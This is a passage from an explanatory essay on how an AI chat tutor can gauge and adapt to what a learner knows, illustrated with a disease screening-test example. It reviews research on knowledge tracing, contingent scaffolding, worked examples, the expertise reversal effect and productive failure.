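| 34% | Counted both the ill and the healthy people who test positive |

A single answer doesn't prove that someone has or hasn't understood, because people make slips or calculate by rote. But it makes one explanation of their thinking more likely than the others, and the model can follow up by asking how they got the answer.

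It's easy to write a question that seems to test understanding but doesn't. Suppose nobody in a town has the disease and someone there tests positive. What is the chance that this person is ill? Everyone can say zero, because they have been told that nobody is ill, and a learner can say it while still believing that the answer is 90% everywhere else. Another question about the same town can expose the belief that healthy people can't test positive. If 1,000 people there take the test, how many will test positive? A learner with that belief will say none, while one who has understood false alarms will say about 90.

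All this requires the tutor to guess the wrong belief in advance. Here the learner has stated it, and teachers and researchers have collected many others for commonly taught subjects. When the model can't guess what the learner is thinking, it can ask them to paraphrase the explanation or say how they would approach the problem. These open questions can reveal unexpected mistakes, although the answers are harder to interpret than a number. A paraphrase is most informative when it includes something new, such as the learner's own example. One that only rearranges the model's sentences shows little more than repetition would.

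### Checking without giving an exam

Many people who ask for an explanation don't want a quiz, and a string of questions from a machine can feel like one. Such questions can be uncomfortable even for students who have agreed to be tutored. Person and colleagues (1995) recommend that tutors probe for gaps anyway, but tell students beforehand so that the questions seem less threatening. A chat model could say at the start that it will sometimes ask the person for the next number, to check whether its steps are the right size.

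The model can also choose checks that move the explanation forward. In ordinary conversation, people seldom stop to test each other, because the next relevant reply usually shows whether they have understood. The model can do the same by asking the learner for the number of false alarms, which the next step uses. People do something similar when they dictate an address in parts. In one exchange that Clark and Brennan reproduce, a speaker says "forty-nine Skipton Place", the listener repeats "forty-one", and the speaker corrects it before going on to the postal district.

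A well-chosen counterexample can also serve both purposes. Person and colleagues reprint a dialogue from Allan Collins, a cognitive scientist who studied how tutors teach by questioning. A student says rice grows in Louisiana because there is a lot of water. The tutor asks about Washington and Oregon, which are also wet, instead of explaining what is missing. The student says rice probably doesn't grow there, and works out that climate and flat land must matter too.

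For the screening test, the model could ask whether a positive result would be as doubtful on a hospital ward where half of the patients have the disease as it was for the learner's mother. Someone who has only memorized that positive results are usually false alarms will say yes, while someone who has understood will say no and may explain why doctors pay attention to symptoms before they order a test. Or the model could ask for a paraphrase, but one the learner may need at home, such as what they would say to a brother who insists that their mother is 90% likely to be ill.

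Time spent on such questions need not reduce learning. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues found that students learned as much from tutors who could only prompt them as from tutors who were free to explain. Those students also had a textbook passage to read, so the result doesn't mean that explanations are unnecessary, but it suggests that a tutor can explain somewhat less to make room for questions. Asking "Do you follow?" also takes up a turn, but in *Constructing Self-Explanations and Scaffolded Explanations in Tutoring*, Chi (1996) lists it among the things tutors do that may not lead to deep understanding.

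Checks can still be too easy or too frequent. Wittwer studied experts who explained things to laypeople by computer, and found that underestimating what a layperson knew harmed their learning as much as overestimating it. Laypeople more often asked questions that revealed trouble understanding when the expert had assumed too much, and asked mainly for information missing from the explanation when the expert had assumed too little. So if the model asks for the number of false alarms and the learner replies "89, but wouldn't a second test sort most of those out?", it can skip the next check and talk about second tests.

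## Keeping a running estimate of what the person knows

One answer can be a slip or a lucky guess, so a tutor has to combine evidence as the conversation goes on. The person whose mother tested positive might say "yes, I follow", then count the false alarms correctly, then get the final division wrong. Knowledge tracing is a family of methods for estimating, from a record like this, the probability that the learner now has a particular skill.

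*Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) sets out the best-known version, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which grew out of software for teaching programming. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching notes, describes it as still the most widely used method at scale. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows how much each kind of evidence counts.

### Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

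The method assumes that a learner either has a skill or lacks it, and uses four numbers for each skill. In the running example, the skill could be counting the healthy people who test positive. The values below are illustrative. A real system would fit them to the records of earlier learners.

- *k* is the probability that the learner has the skill, which starts at 0.40 here.
- *g* (guess) is the probability that someone who lacks the skill answers correctly anyway, here 0.2.
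- *s* (slip) is the probability that someone who has the skill answers wrongly, here 0.1.
- *r* (learning rate) is the probability that someone who lacks the skill picks it up at each step, here 0.15.

The program updates *k* in two stages. It first takes account of the answer:

after a correct answer, *k*′ = *k* · (1 − *s*) / (*k* · (1 − *s*) + (1 − *k*) · *g*)

after a wrong answer, *k*′ = *k* · *s* / (*k* · *s* + (1 − *k*) · (1 − *g*))

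It then allows for the chance that the learner has just learned something:

new *k* = *k*′ + (1 − *k*′) · *r*

The formula for a correct answer is the same as for the screening test, with the skill in place of the disease and a correct answer in place of a positive result. Of 100 learners like this one, 40 have the skill and 60 lack it. 36 of those with the skill and 12 of those without it answer correctly. So 36 of the 48 learners who answer correctly have the skill, which gives an estimate of 0.75, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.79. Of the 52 who answer wrongly, only 4 have the skill. A wrong answer therefore lowers the estimate to 0.08, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.22.

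A second correct answer in a row would raise the estimate from 0.79 to 0.95. Human tutors who move on after two or three correct answers are therefore acting sensibly, at least with these numbers.

The same arithmetic works for other evidence. Suppose 60% of the learners who have the skill say "yes, I follow", and so do 55% of those who lack it. If 40 of 100 learners have the skill, then 24 of the 57 who say yes have it, and the estimate rises only from 40% to 42%. A correct answer is similarly weak evidence if the learner could have copied it. If the answer is still on the screen, and 80% of people without the skill can find it there, *g* is 0.8 instead of 0.2.

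| Evidence | Estimate from the evidence alone | With learning added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wrong answer | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| "Yes, I follow" | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Correct answer that could be copied | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The last column shows a danger in the method. A model that assumes every explanation teaches something could overestimate what the learner has understood. Most of the rise after "yes, I follow" comes from that assumption, which is what a tutor should be checking. Five explanations, each followed by a yes, would take the estimate to 0.79, the same as one correct answer. Without the assumption, five yeses would take it only to 0.51.

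### What the method leaves out

The basic method treats answers only as right or wrong, so it can't represent a wrong belief. On the question with 50 ill people in 1,000, the estimate drops to 0.22 whether a learner says 90% or 5%. But those answers probably come from different mistakes, which need different explanations.

*AdaTutor* (2026) keeps a richer record for its simulated student, a language model that plays the learner. It marks each skill as mastered, unmastered or affected by a particular wrong belief, such as taking "twice as many" to mean "two more". A tutor could keep the same kind of record about a real person, but it would first have to notice the wrong belief, which human tutors seldom do.

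The method also treats knowledge as binary, as *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* explains, so it can't represent partial understanding. It has to classify someone who can do the calculation but can't say why the healthy people matter as either knowing the skill or not knowing it. Splitting the skill in two helps, but then the estimates depend on having the right list of skills. Adak and colleagues warn that a wrong or overly coarse list gives estimates that are consistent with one another but educationally wrong.

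The original version also makes no allowance for forgetting, so an estimate of 0.95 in June is still 0.95 in September. Such an estimate would have been badly wrong for the medical students in Kim and colleagues' trial, whose scores had fallen back almost to where they started after a month. *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey of the field, covers methods that allow skills to fade, some more than others. It also argues that an estimate should account for prerequisites, such as accepting that a healthy person can test positive.

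According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, only the first attempt at each question counts, and systems usually treat a request for help as a wrong answer. This may be reasonable when asking for help means pressing a hint button, but in a conversation it would penalize a learner for asking whether symptoms would change the result. Students who asked that kind of question tended to do better in their exams.

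### Estimating knowledge from conversation

A conventional tutoring program sets its own questions and stores the right answers. In a conversation, someone has to decide which skills each reply involves and whether the reply is correct. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, used GPT-4o to label these in transcripts of mathematics tutoring, with the US Common Core standards as the list of skills. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read a conversation up to the tutor's latest question and estimate the probability that the student has each skill needed to answer it. They averaged these probabilities to predict the chance of a correct reply.

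In one conversation, the student had to find a point Y on the line from X to Z, with XY three times as long as YZ. They correctly worked out that the whole line was about 12.8 long. When the tutor asked how to use this to find Y, the trained model estimated the chance of a correct reply at about 33%, down from 53% for the previous question. The student then made a mistake, dividing 12.8 by 3 instead of 4. The earlier correct answer alone would not have justified lowering the estimate.

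A wrong answer can mean that the student is weak or that the question is hard. To separate the two, Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, had a model judge the student as "good" or "bad" and the next question as "hard" or "easy". The strength of its preference for one word over the other gives a score for ability, *θ*, and a score for difficulty, *d*. A standard formula from educational testing combines them:

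chance of a correct reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *d*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The number *α*, which the researchers fitted to the data, sets how quickly the chance changes as the two move apart.

The two teams used three collections of conversations. One has 153 conversations between students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Another has almost 2,000 between students and human tutors on Eedi, a mathematics platform. The third, MathDial, has more than 2,800 between human tutors and GPT-3.5 acting as the student. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a student's reply would be right.

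| Method | Khanmigo | Eedi | MathDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the more common result | 57.8% | – | 52.6% |
| Bayesian Knowledge Tracing | 51.0% | – | 60.7% |
| Language model reading the conversation | 58.0% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Language model with question difficulty | – | 64.3% | 68.8% |

These results are modest, and the best come from simulated students. With real students using Khanmigo, the trained model was about as accurate as always predicting a correct reply. Given one correct and one wrong reply, it still rated the correct one as more likely to be correct about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. There were few Khanmigo conversations, and Khan Academy's researchers had shortened them for another purpose, so there was little to learn from.

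Adding difficulty hardly improved the predictions, but it lets a tutor see why the predicted chance of a correct answer has dropped. The difficulty scores, though, correlated only moderately (.37) with how often students got things wrong.

An example from Eedi is a reason to be careful with the ability scores too. A tutor was helping a student read a diagram of a bar split into four boxes. The student answered only one of five questions correctly, yet the estimate of their ability rose from 0.22 to 0.63. Huang and colleagues see this as gradual learning with a tutor's guidance, and they may be right, but the student's last reply was still wrong. The model may instead have learned from its training data that students improve as a conversation goes on, which would be the learning-rate problem again.

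The evidence in these studies comes from a single conversation. LongTutor, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether a model can use a long history with one learner. Each of its 1,000 cases includes 199 records of the learner's work, and the model has to find the relevant ones, diagnose the learner's difficulty and then teach. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several recent models on it in *RegulaTutor*. On their own, DeepSeek-v4-pro got 48% of the diagnoses right, GPT-5.6-sol 38% and Kimi-k3 26%.

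RegulaTutor wraps a model in procedures that make it tie each claim about the learner to particular records. It improved diagnosis by 21 points for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, but by an average of only about 3 points for five larger ones, and no combination scored above 52%. Gemini-3.7-flash got much better at finding the evidence (from 57% to 76%) but worse at the diagnosis (from 46% to 38%). It seems that a model can find evidence of what a learner did without working out what the learner misunderstands.

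### Whether the estimate changes the reply

Even a good estimate helps only if it changes what the tutor says. Of the 20 studies in Adak and colleagues' review that estimate what the learner knows, 14 use the estimate to choose what the tutor does next.

One way to test this is to remove information about the learner and see whether the replies change. Borchers and Shou (2025) did so in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, using 75 moments from sessions in which children practised solving equations in a tutoring program while a parent helped. Three models suggested what the parent might say next. The researchers repeated each request with one piece of information left out: the child's correct steps, the child's wrong steps, the program's suggested next step, its hints or the skills involved. They then measured how much the meaning of the replies changed.

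The only clear effect in the 15 comparisons was that Llama 3 70B's suggestions changed when the child's wrong steps were missing. Even that may be a false alarm, since 15 comparisons have a roughly even chance of producing at least one that looks significant by accident.

However, the test could easily have missed a small, sensible adjustment. Under the published procedure, leaving something out counted as having an effect only if it moved the replies further apart than replies paired at random, and most random pairs came from different moments in the sessions. The models also date from 2024, so the result is more a reason to run this kind of test on current models than evidence about them.

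Borchers and Shou also had an automatic classifier rate the suggestions. For responses to mistakes, it rated 68% of suggestions from the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, as sound, compared with 47% and 55% for the others, though the margins of error overlap. One of Llama's typical suggestions was to ask the child what they thought they should do next to solve for *x*. That is decent advice for almost any child, so a good rating doesn't show whether the model took the particular child into account.

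The LongTutor results have a similar gap. DeepTutor, another tutoring system, raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's teaching score from 3.11 to 3.89, but the share of correct diagnoses fell from 48% to 38%. A language model judged the teaching, and it may have scored replies higher when they only looked well adapted. But when Li and colleagues removed the stage that interprets the learner's record, the teaching score fell by 0.16, so the interpretation had some effect on the replies.

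A model can also start at the right level and fail to stay there. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, told four small open models to teach Spanish to a beginner, an intermediate learner or an advanced one. They generated 360 conversations of nine turns each, with the same model playing both tutor and student. At first, the tutors used clearly easier Spanish with beginners. As the conversations went on, the tutors' messages generally became longer and harder to read at every level, and the differences between the levels shrank.

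The simulated student's instructions did not mention a level, so a "beginner" may have written quite advanced Spanish, and the tutor may partly have been matching it. The drift might be smaller with a real beginner. Even so, an instruction at the start of a conversation is evidently not enough to keep the level steady, at least in models of this size. In an explanation of the screening test, the same drift would mean starting with an example of 1,000 people and returning to terms like "sensitivity" and "base rate" a few messages later.

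### Whether a tutor needs an estimate at all

Human tutors seem to teach without keeping a detailed estimate of what the student knows. In 1987 the education researcher Ralph Putnam reported that experienced teachers who tutored children in addition mostly followed a planned script and made little attempt to find out what each child was thinking. VanLehn's review found the same general pattern, and the tutors in the blood circulation studies were poor at diagnosis. Yet one-to-one tutoring generally works better than classroom teaching, so diagnosis may not be what makes tutoring work, and a model might do better to focus on a good script.

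This is a serious argument, but tutors who follow a script still slow down after mistakes and speed up after successes, so they are keeping a crude estimate of what the pupil knows. A script also suits a teacher whose pupils are about the same age and have had the same lessons. A chat model may get the same sentence from a patient, an epidemiologist and a medical student, and no single script would suit all three.

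There is also direct evidence that knowing about the learner helps. In 2005 Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl had computer experts answer laypeople's questions in writing, and showed some experts information about how much the layperson knew. Those experts gave better explanations by adjusting to the particular person rather than writing more simply for everyone. The researchers supplied the information, so the study shows that an accurate estimate helps, but not that a tutor can form one.

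Siler and VanLehn (2003), in *Accuracy of Tutors' Assessments of their Students by Tutoring Context*, tested whether tutors can track what a student knows. Eighty science and engineering students tutored others in physics, half of them face to face and half by typed messages. Some stayed with one student throughout, while others kept switching. Before the last problem, each tutor predicted which concepts their student would know. Tutors who had already worked with the student predicted more accurately than those about to meet a new one, so tutors learn something about individual students as they go.

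Typing did not make these predictions worse. When tutors rated the general ability of a student they knew, their ratings correlated with the student's test score at .69 for tutors who typed and .27 for tutors who talked. With 20 pairs in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The result is still encouraging for a chat model, because the students who typed had produced less than a quarter as many words as those who talked. But the tutors who typed also had more time and a transcript to reread. Both groups of tutors overestimated how much their students knew.

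The estimate only has to be precise enough for the next decision. If the model would ask for the number of false alarms whether *k* is 0.3 or 0.6, it doesn't need to distinguish the two values. The estimate is mostly for deciding whether to go back, ask something or move on and, if the model goes back, which wrong belief to address.

### Starting from the wrong estimate

A model may form an impression of a learner from their spelling, vocabulary or dialect before they have answered any questions. These are weak evidence of what the person knows about screening tests. A nurse writing in her third language may leave out every article and still know exactly what a false-positive rate is.

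Suppose that because of her English, the model starts its estimate at 0.10 instead of 0.40, with the other numbers as before. One correct answer raises the estimate to 0.43, compared with 0.79 if it had started at 0.40. A second correct answer raises it to 0.81. She has to answer one extra question because of the bad first impression, which is tolerable. But if the model asks no questions and just explains at the level it has guessed, nothing corrects the guess, and she gets a slow lecture on things she already knows.

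Huang and colleagues warn that assessments could be less accurate for students from groups underrepresented in the training data. Those students would then face the extra questions or slow lectures in one conversation after another.

A mistake can last even longer in a stored profile. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, describes one tutor that treats a skill as permanently mastered once the learner has shown it, and another that deletes a learner's misconception from its record without checking whether the learner still holds it. The survey found no education benchmark that tests whether a system can detect and undo such errors. It also found that the systems it covered had no rules on who may read, correct or erase stored information, like those US privacy law applies to school records.

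A profile would be safer if it recorded what the learner did and when, such as "answered 34% to the question with 50 ill people, 3 March", instead of a verdict like "understands screening tests". The learner could then see the evidence for the estimate and object to it, and the model could take the date into account. When the medical student comes back after a month, that entry is a good reason to begin with a harder question, but the model should still ask that question before building on the answer from March.

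## How much to explain, and when to give an example

Suppose a model is fairly sure that a learner has forgotten the healthy people who test positive. It could tell the learner that there are 89 of them, or ask a question and let the learner find them. The learner may get stuck and leave if the model gives too little help, but has nothing to do except read if it gives too much.

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors, named the question of how much help to give the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes it as a central point of dispute between people who favour direct instruction and people who favour discovery. Koedinger and Aleven think the best amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on how much the student already knows, and they don't expect either side to be proved right. They think researchers should try to measure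 how the best amount varies with these factors. Current chat models tend to help too much, so the practical difficulty for them is mostly in giving less help.

### More help after failure, less after success

The best-known rule for adjusting help comes from the psychologist David Wood, who introduced the term scaffolding with two colleagues in 1976. In *Development of Helping and Tutoring Skills in Children*, Wood (2021) recalls an experiment with toddlers who had learned to get a cookie out of a transparent tube. When they saw another toddler struggling with the tube, they helped without prompting. People evidently start helping early but take much longer to learn how much help to give.

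Wood's answer was contingent tutoring, in which the tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, built this rule into QUADRATIC, a program that taught algebra to 14- and 15-year-olds. It had five levels of help, from general feedback on an answer to a demonstration of the next step. For the step of counting the false alarms, the levels might look like this:

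| Level | Help |
|---|---|
| 1 | Say whether the learner's answer is right |
| 2 | Ask who else might test positive |
| 3 | Point out that the test wrongly flags some of the 990 healthy people, and ask how many |
| 4 | Explain that it flags 9 in every 100 of them, and ask for 9% of 990 |
| 5 | Work out the 89 for the learner |

A chat model could then follow this procedure:

1. Set a step, with help at the current level.
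2. If the learner gets it right, go down one level for the next step.
3. If the learner gets it wrong or asks for help, go up one level and let them try the same step again.
4. If the learner needed a lot of help with one problem, offer a little at the start of the next, before they ask.

For example, the model starts at level 2 with the learner whose mother tested positive. It asks who else might test positive, and the learner says nobody, because everyone else is healthy. The model goes up to level 3, and the learner guesses 9, having read "9%" as nine people. At level 4, they take 9% of 990 and get 89. The model drops to level 3 for the next step, adding up the positive results. It reminds the learner that they now have two groups of people with positive results and asks how many that makes. The learner says 98. At level 2, the model asks only what this total means for their mother, and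 they say she has 9 chances in 98 of being ill. Because they needed a lot of help, the model gives a small hint with the next problem.

Another person knows some statistics but also began by saying 90%. The same level 2 question is enough to remind them of false positives, and they reply that 9% of 990 is 89, so the answer is 9 in 98. For the next problem, the model gives only the new figures and then says whether their answer is right. If it is, the model has no help left to withdraw and can go on to something harder, such as what a second test would add.

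The rule depends on whether an answer is wrong, but not on why. The novice's first mistake was a false belief about healthy people and the second was a misreading of a percentage, yet both raised the help by one level. A model would do better to use the mistake to choose what the hint is about, and the rule only to choose how much of the step to give away.

### How well the rule works

Early evidence for contingent help came from a 1975 study, recounted in VanLehn (2007), in which Wood and David Middleton watched young children learn to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly showed the child how to assemble the whole puzzle and then asked the child to do the same, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

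In a follow-up experiment in 1978, Wood, Heather Wood and Middleton had tutors teach 32 children by demonstration, by spoken instructions, by switching between the two, or contingently. The children taught contingently did far better than the others when they later worked alone.

The 1978 experiment had only eight children in each group. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated it with 285 three-year-olds and found that contingent help gave no advantage when the children worked alone. The tutors followed their instructions about as closely as those in 1978 had (68.9% of the time, compared with 70%), so careless tutoring probably doesn't explain the different result. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, reports that the other three groups did much the same in both experiments. The contingent group of 1978 stood out because its children had attempted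 the task far more often, which could easily have been chance in such a small group.

Nienke Smit, the lead researcher, says in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* that the result doesn't mean scaffolding never works. Smit also told Hendrick that many of the children lost attention, which may have affected the result. An adult reading about a screening test is a very different learner from those children. Still, the experiment that did most to make the rule famous no longer supports it.

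Wood himself came to doubt that tutors could know in advance when to step in. In a passage that Hendrick quotes, he writes, "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore." A chat model has less choice about timing, because it normally can't respond until the learner sends something. QUADRATIC also left it to pupils to ask for help. This is risky because, as Wood and Wood point out, weaker learners are often less aware that they need help, or more reluctant to ask for it.

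How often a teacher helps may matter too. *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom* (van de Pol, Volman and colleagues, 2015) studied 768 Dutch students aged 12 to 15, working in small groups on a project about the European Union. Some of their 30 teachers had been trained in contingent support. When groups worked alone for longer between the teacher's visits, more contingent support led to higher achievement, after controlling for student effort. When the teacher helped often, less contingent support led to higher achievement and more effort. Students appreciated contingent support more, regardless of how often the teacher helped.

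A chat model replies to every message, so it can help about as often as anyone could. If the Dutch result carries over to chat, that would be a reason to let the learner do several steps before commenting, and not to raise or lower the help after every answer. Whether it carries over is far from certain, because a group of teenagers with a visiting teacher has little in common with one adult typing. The contingent rule is still a reasonable default because it is simple and recovers quickly from a bad first guess, but it is unlikely to produce much learning on its own.

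### Why beginners need more help

People use working memory to hold and combine information. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that working memory can process only a few chunks at a time, whereas long-term memory stores organized knowledge permanently.

A beginner who is given the screening test as percentages has to keep three figures in mind, remember which group each one describes, and hold two products in memory while adding them. Someone who knows statistics already has "true positives out of all positives" in long-term memory and can treat it as one chunk. That leaves them room to consider whether 1% is the right base rate for this patient.

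Worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out step by step, reduce the load on working memory. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some algebra students alternate between studying worked examples and solving problems, while others only solved problems. The students who had studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but did no better on problems of a different kind. The usual explanation for this worked-example effect is that beginners who have to search for a solution have little working memory left for noticing why it works.

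A worked example deliberately shows the whole solution, so a training reward that penalised an AI every time it gave the answer would discourage one of the better ways to start teaching a beginner.

As learners improve, worked examples help them less and can even hinder them. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues called this the expertise reversal effect. In 2001 they reported that trade apprentices learning to program relay circuits benefited from worked examples at first, but learned better by solving problems as they gained experience. More advanced learners have to compare each line of an explanation with what they already know, which takes effort and teaches them nothing. In 2025, Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues pooled 60 experiments and found that beginners learned more with more help, by about half a standard deviation, while advanced learners learned more with less help, by about 0.4 standard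 deviations.

The 42 pupils who used QUADRATIC showed a related pattern. Wood and Wood used an algebra test to divide them into a stronger and a weaker half, and later asked them to expand (*x* + *n*)². The correlations below are adjusted for what the pupils knew beforehand.

| Group | Correlation between number of errors and later score |
|---|---|
| Weaker half (20 pupils) | −.51 |
| Stronger half (22 pupils) | .04 |

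Errors were associated with worse results only among the weaker pupils, who did better if they tended to ask for help instead of risking a mistake. The difference between the weaker and stronger halves just missed statistical significance. Pupils also decided when to ask, so those who asked sensibly may have been better learners anyway. But it makes sense that mistakes would harm a beginner's learning more. Someone who knows about false positives will probably notice that 90% can't be right, but a beginner who doesn't know about them may only come to believe it more firmly.

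After controlling for prior knowledge, Wood and Wood also found that pupils who took longer over each step learned more (a correlation of .36). Without that control, the correlation was slightly negative, because the stronger pupils were both faster and more successful. A model that takes quick replies as a sign of learning could be mistaking prior knowledge for new learning.

A tutor can fade a worked example by leaving out more of it each time. For the screening test, the model might first work through the case with 10 ill people in 1,000. It could then take a disease that affects 20 in 1,000, say that 18 of the ill people test positive, and let the learner work out how many of the 980 healthy people do too. About 88 do, so 18 of the 106 positive results, or 17%, are real. The learner could do a third case alone, but they don't need it if they get the second one right before the model has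 finished explaining it. The model should also save at least one case, such as the one with 100 ill people, so that it can test the learner on something new.

### Choosing an example

A worked example is useful to someone who doesn't yet know the method. It is less useful to someone who can follow every line but still thinks the answer must be wrong, or who can do the calculation but doesn't know what the formula means.

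#### A concrete case before the rule

Beginners usually do better when they see the example of 1,000 people before Bayes' rule. If the formula comes first, they can only put numbers into it. Once they have counted the two groups, each part of the formula refers to people they have already thought about. The product *t* · *b* is 0.009, which is the 9 ill people per 1,000 who test positive, and *f* · (1 − *b*) is 0.089, which is the 89 false alarms.

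A learner who is given a concrete case may remember only the case. After the count, the AI should state the general idea, which is to compare the ill people who test positive with everyone who tests positive. It can then ask the learner to apply the idea to another subject, such as faulty tax returns.

Whole-number counts are especially helpful for the disease test because they already reflect how rare the disease is. The test's 90% is a share of the ill people and its 9% is a share of the healthy people, so the learner can't sensibly add or compare them. The 9 and the 89 are both counts from the same 1,000 people, only 10 of whom are ill, so the learner just has to add them and divide 9 by the total.

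This works only if both counts come from the same population. Suppose a model writes that the test flags 90 of every 100 ill people and 9 of every 100 healthy people. These are also whole numbers, but they leave out the base rate. A learner who combines them gets 90 out of 99, or 91%, and becomes more convinced of the original mistake.

#### A contrasting case

Comparing two cases that differ in one respect helps someone who has a definite wrong belief. The hospital ward where half of the patients have the disease is a good comparison with the original 1,000 people. For every 1,000 patients there, the test flags 450 of the 500 who are ill and 45 of the 500 who are healthy, so 450 of the 495 positive results (91%) are correct.

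| | Ill people who test positive | Healthy people who test positive | Chance of illness after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 ill | 9 | 89 | 9% |
| 500 in 1,000 ill | 450 | 45 | 91% |

On the ward, the learner's answer of 90% is almost right. Because the test is the same in both cases, the learner can see that the difference comes from how common the disease is. The comparison also keeps them from feeling that their answer was stupid. If the model also changed the test's accuracy, they couldn't tell which change mattered.

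The learner still has to see the conflict with what they thought. Chi and colleagues describe an analysis of physics tutoring in which students were more likely to learn a rule if they had made an error and recognized it. So the model should ask for a prediction about the ward before showing the result.

#### An analogy, and where it breaks

Some learners accept the arithmetic but can't believe that a good test could be wrong so often. An analogy can make this seem less strange. An office fire alarm goes off for almost every fire, but also for burnt toast. Burnt toast is much more common than fire, so most alarms are false even though the alarm works properly.

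The analogy is a poor guide to what the learner should do. Office workers get used to ignoring alarms, and anyone who is unsure can look for smoke. But a patient can't see whether they have the disease, so they still need the follow-up appointment. The model should explain this difference in the same message as the analogy. Otherwise a learner could understand the statistics and still skip the appointment.

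An analogy also works only if the learner knows the thing used as a comparison better than the one they are asking about. Comparing a false positive to a fire alarm would only slow down a nurse who has seen hundreds of false positives.

### Explaining or asking

In most tutoring sessions, the tutor does most of the talking. Chi and colleagues recorded 11 tutors teaching eighth-graders about blood circulation. On average, the tutor made 327 explanatory statements per session and the student asked 14 questions. The tutors began explaining immediately after 35% of the sentences in the text, usually before the student showed any sign of wanting an explanation.

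A week later the same tutors taught different students, but were told to avoid explaining and to use prompts such as "What do you think?" instead. Their explanations fell from 327 to 7 per session, and their students' statements rose from 206 to 375. Both sets of sessions lasted about 1.8 hours.

The two groups learned about equally well. On the easiest questions, the students who got almost no explanation scored 65%, and those whose tutors had explained freely scored 64%. On the hardest questions, which asked students to apply what they had learned to health problems, the first group scored 41% and the second 31%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with 11 students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

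When tutors were kept from explaining, students turned to their textbook passage instead, making about 100 statements of reading per session compared with 12 when tutors could explain. Someone who asks a chat model about a screening test may have no text to turn to except the model's replies.

In the first round, nine of the tutors happened to state the answers to some of the test questions outright. Their students earned 75% of the marks on those questions, compared with 44% for the students the same tutors later prompted. Telling people something is therefore a good way to teach them that particular thing. But the two groups had similar scores overall, so the prompted students must have done better on the questions whose answers no tutor had stated.

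This suggests dividing the work according to what the learner could figure out. Nobody can deduce that a test wrongly flags 9% of healthy people, so the model should state it. The learner can then work out what this means for 990 people and why it matters to someone with a positive result.

Research on self-explanation supports asking for the second kind. In self-explanation, learners explain material to themselves as they go, filling in what the text leaves out. In a 1994 experiment that Chi and colleagues describe, a tutor prompted 14 students to explain a similar text to themselves, while 10 others read it twice. The prompted students scored 0.37 standard deviations higher and gained most on the harder questions.

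A listener may not need to contribute much. Chi recounts a 1992 experiment by Stephanie Teasley in which fourth-graders tried to discover what a mystery key did in a spaceship simulation. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and Teasley let only some of them talk. Children who could talk gave better explanations than those who couldn't, but pairs who talked did no better than children who talked to themselves. A chat model might therefore help just by asking "Why do you think that is?", although a learner whose explanation is wrong will still need a correction.

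Tutors' explanations seem to work best when the learner has a use for them. Chi studied one physics student with seven misconceptions. Only two went away during tutoring, one after a hint and the other after the tutor answered the student's question. The tutor often gave long explanations unrelated to the student's confusion. This is only one student, but the result fits what people say about being lectured.

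Asking also takes longer. VanLehn notes that students usually cover the same material faster by listening or reading than by producing something of their own, so explaining may be the better choice when an idea is new to someone. The best method changes as the learner goes from making sense of an idea to handling unusual cases, and then to using it fluently. For a new idea, the model could explain it in two sentences and then ask the person to use that explanation.

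### Letting the learner fail first

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, recommends that students try a problem before being taught how to solve it. He calls this productive failure, because most of the students fail. In a 2014 experiment with ninth-graders in India, half the students tried to invent a measure of how spread out a set of numbers was, and were then taught the standard deviation. The other half had the lesson first and then solved problems. Both groups did routine calculations about equally well, but those who had tried the problem first understood the concept better and did better on new kinds of problem.

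Kapur's explanation is that a failed attempt makes students recall what they already know and notice what is missing. When they are taught the lesson afterward, they know what question it answers.

Critics reply that novices need direct instruction. Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark argued in 2006 that students with little guidance overload their working memory and may learn mistakes. Van de Pol and colleagues cite their article when they say there is general agreement that students need at least some guidance. In a well-known 2004 experiment, David Klahr and Milena Nigam taught some third- and fourth-graders how to design a fair test in science and left others to discover it. Seventy-seven percent of those they taught mastered the method, compared with 23% of the others.

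These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kapur's students all got the lesson in the end and Klahr and Nigam's discovery group never did. In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies and found that students who tried the problem before the lesson did better by 0.36 standard deviations on average. For children in second to fifth grade, however, the results favoured teaching first. Kapur was assessing his own method, but his critics would have predicted the exception for younger children. Trying the problem first helps only if learners know enough to make a sensible attempt.

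A chat model has a particular reason to keep the struggle short, because someone who fails in a chat can leave before the explanation, while students who fail in a classroom are still there when the lesson begins. The person with the sick mother should not spend twenty minutes trying to work out Bayes' rule alone, though a medical student with a free evening might enjoy it.

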